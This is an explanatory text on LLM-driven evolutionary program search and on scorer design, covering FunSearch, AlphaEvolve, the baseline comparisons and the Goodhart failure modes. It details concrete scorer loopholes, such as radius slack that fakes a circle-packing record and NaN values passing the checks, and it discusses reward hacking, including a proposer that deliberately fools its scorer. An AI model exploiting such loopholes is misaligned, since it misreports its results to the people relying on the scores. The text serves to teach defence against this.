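Some qualities, such as readability, have no formula. A scorer can count the lines in a program and measure how deeply its loops are nested, but code can do well on both measures and still be hard to understand. A language model can grade the code on whether the names make sense, whether the comments match what the code does, and whether a newcomer could follow it. It can also explain the grade in words that the proposer can use.

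Google Cloud advises against using a language model's rubric as the live score, calling it "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". Noise matters because a search keeps the candidates with the highest grades, and some of those grades are high only by luck. Systematic errors are worse because the search selects for whatever the grader overrates. If the grader gives higher grades to long comments, the search will produce long comments, whether or not they explain anything. A candidate might even get a higher grade for including a comment that praises the code's clarity.

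Repeated grading reduces noise. If each of five judgments is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But five calls to the same model probably all favor long comments, and voting can't remove an error that all five share.

*MEMENTO* (2026), which evolves control programs, has language models vote on the scorer instead of on the candidates. A model writes several possible scorers, and one is chosen by a majority of independent model judgments. That scorer stays fixed while the programs evolve, so no candidate can influence the judges. People can also inspect it before the search begins.

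Google Cloud's alternative starts with human judgments. An expert looks at pairs of outputs and picks the better one each time, and the user fits a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to the choices:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(a − b))).

Here a and b are lists of measured features, such as line count and nesting depth, and w is the list of weights that best explains the expert's choices. The score for A is the weighted sum w·a. It is fast to compute and gives the same answer every time. But it includes only the features the user thought to measure, and it may be inaccurate for programs unlike those the expert saw. For example, if the expert preferred short functions, the search may split the code into dozens of tiny, meaningless ones.

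A language model's readability grade is probably safest as a tie-breaker between candidates that perform equally well. If the grade is wrong, the user may then get a less readable program, but not a slower or less accurate one.

### Packing 27 circles

The task is to place 27 circles of any size inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In August 2026 an AI coding agent raised the record from 2.685350025228, set in 2011, to 2.685978684198, a gain of about 0.00063, according to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026). This is the company's own account, but Packomania's independent record table, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, lists the new packing and its sum. Cognizant describes the old record as unchallenged since 2011. Packomania's table was offline from 2012 until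 July 23, 2026, eleven days before the new entry, and its absence may partly explain why nobody had beaten the record.

Let circle i have centre (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i > 0. It stays inside the walls if

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i and r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i,

and it does not overlap circle j if

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)².

In a good packing many circles touch, and the new record has 82 contacts. Computers usually round numbers to about 16 digits, so two touching circles can appear to overlap very slightly. A programmer who doesn't want to reject good packings for this reason might allow a small slack, E:

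```python
from math import hypot

E = 0.0001                        # slack for rounding errors

def score(circles):               # a list of (x, y, r)
    for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(circles):
        if min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y) < r - E:
            return float("-inf")  # crosses a wall
        for u, v, s in circles[:i]:
            if hypot(x - u, y - v) < r + s - E:
                return float("-inf")  # overlaps another circle
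    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

The slack is large enough to fake a record. If every radius in a valid packing increases by e/2, where e is the slack, the scorer still accepts the packing. For each pair, r_i + r_j grows by e, which is exactly the overlap the scorer permits. Each circle crosses a wall by at most e/2, which is also permitted. The sum of the 27 radii therefore rises by 27 × e/2 = 13.5e.

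At e = 0.0001 the gain is 0.00135, more than twice the gain of the real record. Someone could take the 2011 packing, add 0.00005 to each radius without moving any circle, and get a score of 2.68670, above the real record of 2.68598.

Making only the walls strict doesn't solve the problem. The enlarged circles stick out by at most e/2 on each side, so they fit in a square of side 1 + e. Adding e/2 to every coordinate and then dividing the coordinates and radii by 1 + e brings the circles back inside the walls. This reduces the gain by about 2.7e, to about 10.8e, or 0.00108.

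A smaller slack helps, but records can improve by very small amounts. According to Packomania, the record for 26 circles rose in July 2026 from 2.635977394754 to 2.635983084918, a gain of less than 0.000006. Enlarging 26 circles to use up a slack of one millionth gains 0.000013, more than twice as much.

The short scorer has two worse faults. It never counts the circles, so a candidate could return the best known packing of 28, whose radii add up to 2.7377. It also accepts NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Any less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a circle with NaN as its x-coordinate passes both checks, even if its radius is a billion.

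The repaired version reads the answer as text and checks it with exact fractions:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

FAIL = float("-inf")

def score(text):                  # 27 lines, each "x y r"
    try:
        circles = [[Fraction(t) for t in line.split()]
                   for line in text.splitlines()]
    except (ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return FAIL               # something is not a number
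    if len(circles) != 27 or any(len(c) != 3 for c in circles):
        return FAIL
    for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(circles):
        if r <= 0 or r > min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y):
            return FAIL
        for u, v, s in circles[:i]:
            if (x - u)**2 + (y - v)**2 < (r + s)**2:
                return FAIL
    return float(sum(r for x, y, r in circles))
```

The candidate runs as a separate process with a time limit and prints its 27 lines, so the scorer receives text rather than an arbitrary object. Python's Fraction type rejects NaN and stores each printed decimal exactly. Comparing squared distances avoids square roots, which fractions can't always represent, so the checks need no rounding or tolerance. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, verified the 26-circle record in the same way by checking 429 wall and overlap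 inequalities. For 27 circles there are 459, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

Candidates that don't exploit the scorer now have to handle rounding themselves. They can subtract 10⁻¹² from every radius before printing, which is more than enough if they print 16 decimal places. That lowers the sum by 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about one 20-millionth of the gain of the 2026 record. Cognizant's agent ended its solver with a rescaling step for the same purpose, and Sander's checker shrinks the radii itself before recomputing their sum.

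A hard gate works well here because valid packings, such as 27 tiny circles, are easy to find. The sum of the radii is already smooth, so the search can improve on them without partial credit for overlaps. The scorer could also report which pair overlaps most and by how much, so that the proposer can tell a rounding error from a bad layout.

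## Running the search

Once a scorer is in place, the remaining choices are which earlier programs go into the next prompt, how much of a program the proposer may rewrite, and what to do when the scores stop rising. FunSearch handles all three with a few simple rules.

### FunSearch step by step

Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position, where sums of 3 and 6 also count as zero. The aim is to make the collection as large as possible. Locked code, called the skeleton, starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The proposer writes only the function that gives each list its priority, which in the seed program returns the same number for every list.

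The search then runs as follows:

1. The controller divides the database into separate groups, called islands, and puts a copy of the seed on each.
2. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and then two programs from that island, favouring high scores.
3. It puts the weaker program first, under the name `priority_v0`, and the stronger one second, as `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, and the proposer fills it in.
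4. The scorer runs the new program on several inputs, such as different values of n, and combines the results, for example by taking their mean.
5. A valid program joins the island that its parents came from.
6. Every four hours, the controller empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island, chosen at random.

The prompt shows two versions in order of quality, so the natural continuation is a third, better version. Two examples worked better than one, and adding more brought little benefit. The search uses separate islands because a single population can fill up with closely related programs that no small edit improves. If that happens on one island, the search continues on the others, and the next reset gives the stuck island a better starting point. Resets reduce variety somewhat, because half the islands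 then descend from programs on the other half.

Picking a program within an island takes two steps. The controller first groups programs that have identical scores on every input. It chooses group i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), where T = T₀·(1 − (m mod N)/N).

Here s_i is the group's combined score, m is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are constants. Suppose an island holds the four rules from the bin-packing miniature, with scores of −6, −7, −8 and −9. At T = 1 the controller picks them with probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. At T = 0.5 the probability is about 86% for the best rule and 0.2% for the worst. As the island fills up, T falls towards zero and the choice narrows to the best programs. Each time m reaches a multiple of N, T returns to T₀ and weaker programs become more likely to be picked again.

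The controller then picks a program from the chosen group, favouring shorter ones. Two programs with the same average score that do well on different inputs are in different groups, so both kinds can supply parents. If two programs score the same on every input, only their length affects which is more likely to be picked.

### What FunSearch found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, larger than any known when the paper appeared in December 2023. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size.

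Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the *capacity* is the smallest number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds. The 512-list set gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, on the capacity, but earlier work had already reached 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore searched for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Their first success raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

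The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set it built unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which let it reach much higher dimensions. This raised the lower bound to 2.2202, still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

For online bin packing, the search started from *best fit*, the round 1 rule in the miniature. On lists of 5,000 items drawn from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling problems, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more. On lists of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. Several of the evolved rules were similar to the round 3 rule. They put an item into the fullest bin only if the fit was very tight,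 and otherwise chose a bin with more room.

### Evolving ideas as well as code

FunSearch's results took about a million proposals from a fairly small, fast model. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, set out to use far fewer. Each candidate in their system, EoH, consists of a few sentences describing an idea, called a *thought*, and a Python function that implements it. The model writes the thought before the code.

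EoH also varies the instructions it gives the model. It may provide several parents and have the model write a heuristic (a practical rule) that is as different as possible from them, or a new one built on an idea they share. It may instead provide a single parent for the model to improve, adjust by changing its numerical settings, or simplify by removing redundant parts. For bin packing, EoH used each of these five instructions 20 times per round, then kept the 20 best heuristics, old or new. Twenty rounds took 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

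EoH chooses parents quite evenly. It picks the heuristic ranked r out of N with probability proportional to 1/(r + N), so the best of 20 is only about twice as likely to become a parent as the worst. Most of the selection happens at the end of each round, when EoH keeps only 20 of up to 120 heuristics.

On 5,000-item lists, the best EoH heuristic and FunSearch's published one both used 0.80% more bins than the minimum. FunSearch's rule did better on 10,000 items with the same bins, by 0.33% to 0.61%, and worse in most of the other tests, including one with larger bins where it lost even to best fit. Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered, with three runs of each version:

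| Version | Average excess bins, 5,000-item lists |
|---|---|
| EoH, with thoughts and code | 0.66% |
| Thoughts only in the evolutionary prompts | 2.13% |
| Code only | 2.57% |
| No evolution, 10,000 independent queries | 2.44% |

This is good evidence for evolution on this task, because independent sampling had five times as many queries and still left nearly four times the excess. It is less clear how well the result carries over to newer models, because many of them reason in words before writing code and may get part of the benefit of thoughts without a special system.

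ReEvo, another system from 2024, adds written reflections to the search. A language model compares a better candidate with a worse one, writes down what might explain the difference, and passes its notes to the model that writes the next candidate. Over a run, the system also condenses these notes into longer-term advice. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) lists ReEvo under the title *Large Language Models as Hyper-Heuristics with Reflective Evolution*.

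A score shows only which of two programs did better, so a one-sentence reflection on why can save the proposer from working it out again. But the reflection explains a difference in scores, so if one program won through a loophole in the scorer, an accurate reflection would direct the proposer to that loophole.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines, mainly because the proposer doesn't have to write out the whole program again. It returns a list of edits, each quoting a passage of the current program and giving its replacement. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

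Novikov and colleagues used two models in AlphaEvolve. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The prompts could include equations, whole papers and the results of earlier programs. A language model could also suggest instructions for the prompt, which AlphaEvolve evolved in a separate database. For the programs, it combined islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind.

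Since AlphaEvolve needs far fewer proposals than FunSearch, it can test each one more thoroughly. FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 computing hours to test a candidate, with an evaluation cascade to remove weak ones early. It can also handle several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that adding scores often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so including several of them in a prompt gives the proposer more varied examples.

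The best-known result concerned matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Each candidate in AlphaEvolve's run was a program that searched for methods that use fewer multiplications. The scorer measured the fewest multiplications the program achieved for each matrix size, and the share of random starts that reached that number. The second measure let the search keep making progress when the first wasn't improving. AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, and improved on the best known counts for 14 matrix sizes in all.

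The scorer enforced the requirement that the methods be exact by rounding their entries to whole or half numbers. The prompt also included an instruction to write programs whose solutions were already close to such numbers.

In the data-centre task, AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks machines for an incoming job. The simulator graded how well each function avoided stranding resources, for example by filling a machine's memory while leaving its processors idle. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The winning function was

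score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A job that would use 20% of both the processing capacity and the memory scores −2.4, and one that would use 80% of both scores −3.6. A job that would use 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. The function therefore penalizes uneven use more than heavy use. After Google adopted the function, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

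A third project searched for a better rule for dividing up matrices in the code that multiplies them when Google trains Gemini. The scorer timed each candidate rule on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes collected from users, and the team kept the other half for testing. The best rule made this code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution, which put the same initial program in every prompt, did clearly worse on both problems for the same computing budget. So did a version without background information in the prompt. Using only a small model, evolving only one function, or leaving the prompt's instructions fixed also worsened results on matrix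 multiplication. They ran each version three times. But both problems are among AlphaEvolve's published successes, so evolution may be unusually useful on them.

### Constructions, searches and general rules

A user also chooses what the evolved program should do. In direct construction, the program builds one mathematical object, such as a graph. Georgiev and colleagues think searching among programs helps here because the best objects often have short descriptions in code. Many of the messy, nearly good objects that trap an ordinary search lack short descriptions, so a search among short programs may never encounter them.

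Georgiev and colleagues used what they call *search mode* for objects with no neat description, evolving the time-limited search programs described earlier. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and searches for a better one. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. The final object is often the product of a chain of programs, so the last program's high score partly reflects the improvements made by earlier ones, and it may do badly from a fresh start.

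Georgiev and colleagues use *generaliser mode* to mean searching for one construction that works at every size. They used it to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite space. In three dimensions, with p points on each line, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The first two terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement was small.

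The scorer tested only a limited number of primes, so a high score couldn't prove that a formula held for infinitely many. Google's Deep Think, a reasoning system, supplied the proofs, and another system, AlphaProof, put one into a form a computer could check. The mathematicians had to check the proofs for the more complicated four- and five-dimensional constructions by hand.

Georgiev and colleagues got significantly better results by including related problems in one experiment, even when they wanted good objects rather than a formula. For example, a search program that works for 11 points in the plane is a reasonable starting point for 12.

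### Parallel runs, model choice and cost

Georgiev and colleagues tested how parallel computing affects the search, using an inequality from mathematical analysis that was quick to score. They ran 100 experiments with 2 parallel threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. Searches with more threads beat the best published bound sooner but used more language-model calls, because each thread makes its own calls. The best number of threads therefore depends on whether the researcher is shorter of time or money.

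On the same problem, they compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of input text and 30 times less per unit of output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, its total cost was between a fifteenth and a seventh of the expensive model's. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to do many search runs with the cheap model, which cost a few dollars in total.

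That doesn't hold for every problem. On the Nikodym set problem, where a hint in the prompt had made such a difference, the cheap model never found the most elaborate sets. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but add variety.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) changed the mixture of models during the run. They wanted to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. For the first 100 iterations, they used the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise. By the third hundred iterations, they were using the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 60% of the time. They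 found that the cheaper models could design a basic program, but the last improvements needed a stronger model.

Searching each grid size cost about $15 to $30. For three sizes, the best grid matched a known upper bound, which settled the exact answer for the first time. But Bhan and colleagues also tried seven sizes with known answers and reached the right number for only four, so their best grids for other sizes may well fall short of the maximum.

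### Comparing evolution with plain sampling

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is to ask a model for many independent programs and keep the best. Gideoni and colleagues tested this method and a slightly more elaborate one, *sequential conditioned sampling*, which generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompts, and repeats this for a few rounds. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

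Independent sampling and sequential sampling were each compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 per problem, the same family of models, and prompts with little expert advice. The two sampling methods were surprisingly competitive given how simple they are. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably on a smaller budget. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the expense, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

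With 50 programs per problem, the two simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, both beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 tasks that required practical rules for hard optimisation problems. In machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on 6 of 10, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only 2. So feedback from earlier programs helped in the competitions, even without selection by score.

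However, AlphaEvolve did far better than the other methods on one mathematical problem, the kissing number in 11 dimensions. Its published result is 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models often list the spheres' positions directly and, at least at first, don't build on known constructions. AlphaEvolve's advantage could come from its search, its larger budget or the expert knowledge in its set-up, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

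*CodeEvolve* (2025) offers some evidence that the choice of search method matters. Its open-source system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets. All three systems are evolutionary, though, so the result doesn't show that evolution beats plain sampling.

Budgets can also be matched in several ways. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that the usual practice, counting proposals, is unfair to independent sampling. Tokens are short pieces of text, and a model's price and computing needs depend on how many it processes. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some of its predecessors and tends to grow during a run, while a prompt for an independent sample contains only the task.

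Oved and colleagues compared the token use of evolutionary proposals and independent samples in 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, covering five tasks and three evolutionary systems. A proposal used between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used nearly six times as many tokens as a sample. Comparing 1,000 proposals with 1,000 samples therefore gives evolution about six times the compute.

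Oved and colleagues redid the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method and excluded programs that had exploited the scorers in two of the tasks. Evolution's lead over sampling was then 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and in one of those 12 sampling was slightly ahead. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute this larger lead to the task, which has a long series of possible improvements, so further edits to a good program keep improving it.

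Counting tokens is clearly fairer than counting proposals, but it changed the results less than the paper's argument suggests. With those invalid programs removed, evolution's lead outside the Heilbronn problem was already 6% or less by proposal count. Switching to tokens reduced the average lead across all 15 combinations from 9% to 7%. Removing the invalid programs mattered far more. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program had scheduled only three of them. Among programs that scheduled all 300, its lead was 2%.

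Percentages can also make a lead look smaller than it is. Two of the evolutionary systems beat sampling by 4% on circle packing. If the radii add up to about 2.6, that is a difference of about 0.1, more than a hundred times the gain that set the 2026 record for 27 circles. Plain sampling may be good enough for a company that wants a decent packing, but someone trying to set a record would need the evolved program.

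The token comparison also stopped early because Oved and colleagues had only enough independent samples to compare about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then, doubling the number of samples brought no gain on circle packing and small gains on most other tasks, while evolution was still improving, so its advantage would probably grow with a larger budget. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite later work on formal proofs in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

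### How much the set-up contributes

These comparisons suggest that evolution often contributes little to the success and sometimes a lot, depending on whether a single attempt can produce a good program. They are more informative about the set-up, because the simple methods received the same problem statement and scorer as the evolutionary ones. If both kinds of method reach similar results, much of the success probably comes from the problem statement, the scorer and the language model, which they share.

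Changing the set-up sometimes had a larger effect than changing the search method, as with the reformulated uncertainty inequality. FunSearch's cap-set bound rose by 0.0004 in the first search and by another 0.0018 after people restricted the search to symmetric sets, so about four fifths of the improvement came after that change. An evolved program gave them the idea for the restriction, so the search contributed to the second gain too.

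This is why it makes little sense to assign the set-up a fixed percentage of the credit. However good the scorer is, the search still has to produce the programs, and even a very good search can't leave the space the user has given it. The set-up decides which improvements are possible and which ones count. That may be why the mathematicians Bäuerle and colleagues studied put so much effort into revising their set-ups.

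The scorer matters just as much when independent sampling replaces evolution. Sampling doesn't use scores to choose parents, but the search still returns the program with the highest score. If a loophole in the scorer is easy enough for a model to find in one attempt, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will probably exploit it.

A sensible first step is to spend a small part of the budget on independent samples and inspect the best few by hand. This can reveal the scorer's mistakes before an evolutionary run builds on them. If the samples are valid and drawing more brings no improvement, the best one can seed an evolutionary run, much as in the experiment by Sakarvadia and colleagues.

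## Deciding how far to push an imperfect scorer

If a score measured the intended goal exactly, more search could never make the result worse. But most scores contain some error, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates also favours those whose scores are too high. Depending on the kind of error, this may only exaggerate the improvement, or it may make the result worse.

### How luck inflates the winning score

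Suppose n candidates are equally good, but each score includes a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest score will be too high by an average of 1.54s when n is 10, 2.51s when n is 100 and 3.24s when n is 1,000. If the error in measured running time has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, the winner among 1,000 equally fast programs will seem, on average, about 6.5 milliseconds faster than it is.

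Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both normal. Measuring leads from the average candidate, and with errors that average zero, it becomes

expected true lead = apparent lead × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

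If candidates' quality and the scorer's error vary equally, half of the top candidate's apparent lead is real. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates appears to be 3.5 above average but is really about 1.8 above. With 1,000 candidates, the apparent lead is 4.6 and the real one is 2.3. More search still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

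Measuring candidates more accurately can help more than generating more of them. In the same example, a user who can make 1,000 measurements could test 250 candidates four times each and average the results. The winner would be about 2.5 above average, compared with 2.3 for testing 1,000 candidates once each, and the run would need only a quarter as many proposals.

### Keeping whatever scores better

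A search that replaces its current program whenever a candidate scores higher can make the program worse if most changes are bad. Suppose a change makes a program worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. One noisy comparison will still show an improvement about 16% of the time. If the search tries four such changes with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 50%, and with sixteen it is 94%. Trying more candidates per round then makes the program deteriorate faster, even though every replacement is recorded as a gain. Hu and Tang (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for searches that draw fresh test cases each round.

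They also ran such loops, with Qwen language models rewriting their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

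The gap was especially misleading when a newer model started from an instruction that already worked well. In the four planned runs on each of two tasks, loops with 16 items showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. These experiments evolved instructions, not code, and a benchmark with thousands of cases would have much less noise. But program searches use the same keep-if-better step, often for many more rounds.

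### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and random error is the simplest. They call it *regressional* Goodhart, because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, a program may win a speed test partly through lucky timing.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. Shorter programs are often easier to read, so length may seem a reasonable proxy for readability. But a search that pushes length down far enough will go beyond the programs the scorer's author had in mind and produce single-letter names and several operations crammed into each line. Sometimes the relationship breaks down because the real system behaves differently past a certain point. For example, a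 simulator might predict job times well until the machines are nearly full, when real machines overheat and slow down.

In *causal* Goodhart, raising the score doesn't produce the goal, even though the two used to be correlated. For example, careful programmers tend to write many checks for bad input and make few mistakes. If a scorer rewards the number of checks, the search will add checks without reducing mistakes in the rest of the code.

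*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different aims. For example, a company might evolve a spam filter and score it on last month's messages. Once the winning filter is in use, spammers will change their wording to get past it. A proposer could also be adversarial if it deliberately wrote code to fool the scorer, but a search can find a loophole without any such intent.

The remedies for these errors differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian statistics can correct regressional errors, which here means using something like the formula above to shrink the winner's lead. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because data about ordinary candidates may show nothing about extreme ones. Repeated timing, for example, would never have shown that the simulator ignored overheating.

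### Why rare, large errors are worse

More search keeps helping when the scorer's errors are normally distributed, but this result depends on large errors being extremely rare. With a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations occurs about once in 10²³ measurements. A distribution with *heavy tails* produces large errors much more often.

Suppose again that quality and ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the timer that adds 10 to its score, regardless of quality. In a search of 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none triggers it, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.6 above the mean. In a search of 1,000, at least one candidate will probably trigger the fault and win because of it. The winner's average quality falls to about 1.0, whereas it would have risen to 2.3 without the fault.

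*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case, where the score is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Intuitively, a very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from high quality.

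The errors of many program scorers seem to follow a heavy-tailed distribution more closely than a bell curve, because software faults have no typical size. The first circle-packing scorer above would have accepted a circle with a radius of a billion. A user who estimates the error by timing a few ordinary candidates won't discover a fault like that.

### When the score leaves something out

A noiseless score can still be wrong if it omits something the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that optimises such a score. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's score rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one. The robot keeps raising the score, either to its maximum or without limit.

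The robot can raise its score by moving resources from an ignored attribute to a scored one, and it has no reason to stop until the ignored attribute reaches its minimum. The person may gain from the early trades, but if each further increase in the scored attribute is worth less to them, the losses will eventually exceed the gains.

The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, fully optimising the score by any method will push the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

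For example, suppose a program's speed and accuracy can add up to at most 10, and its value to the user is speed times accuracy. The scorer measures only speed.

| Program | Speed (the score) | Accuracy | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| After some search | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| After more search | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises throughout, but the user should stop at a speed of 5. Beyond a speed of 8, the seed program is better. The loss is limited here because accuracy can't fall below zero.

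Only some of the theorem's assumptions fit program search. Users usually value things they haven't scored, and a program that is already fast gains little from becoming slightly faster. But a seed program may be so wasteful that a search can improve speed and accuracy together for a long time before it has to trade one for the other. Program searches also rarely optimise completely, because a run ends when its budget runs out and the proposer may never write the edit that sacrifices accuracy for a little more speed. Finally, some omitted qualities can't fall very far in value. For example, someone can rewrite the winning program if it is unreadable. Other omissions are more serious, since a program that silently corrupts customer records can do more harm than good.

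Users can also change the conditions under which the search runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that increases in the score are real gains if the attributes it ignores stay constant and it matches the person's values on the rest. In program search, correctness gates, memory limits and locked code help keep ignored attributes from changing. But they can protect only what the user has thought of, and an attribute may be missing from the score because the user never thought of it.

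Another remedy in the model is to update the score as the robot works. At each stage, the person scores the attributes that matter most in the current state, then revises the list before the robot has moved too far. This guarantees improvement if the robot gives up ignored attributes only in exchange for scored ones, and if it moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) provides some evidence that changing the scorer helps in practice. A search that replaced its scorer as it ran found a stronger coding agent than searches with a fixed scorer did. Someone still has to make sure the new scorer is better than the old one, since a search could go through a series of bad ones.

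### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise however the search proceeds. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy and a goal are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) but goal(π) > goal(π′).

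The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two plans, though it may score them equally when the owner prefers one. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

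Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are unavoidable over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, unless the proxy and the goal rank policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. They also prove that every finite set of policies has a useful proxy without reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies' *visit counts* not all lie on one line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation.

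A program search compares a finite number of candidates, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply. But the existence of a safe proxy doesn't help a user find it. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs, and almost any practical scorer will rank some pairs in the wrong order.

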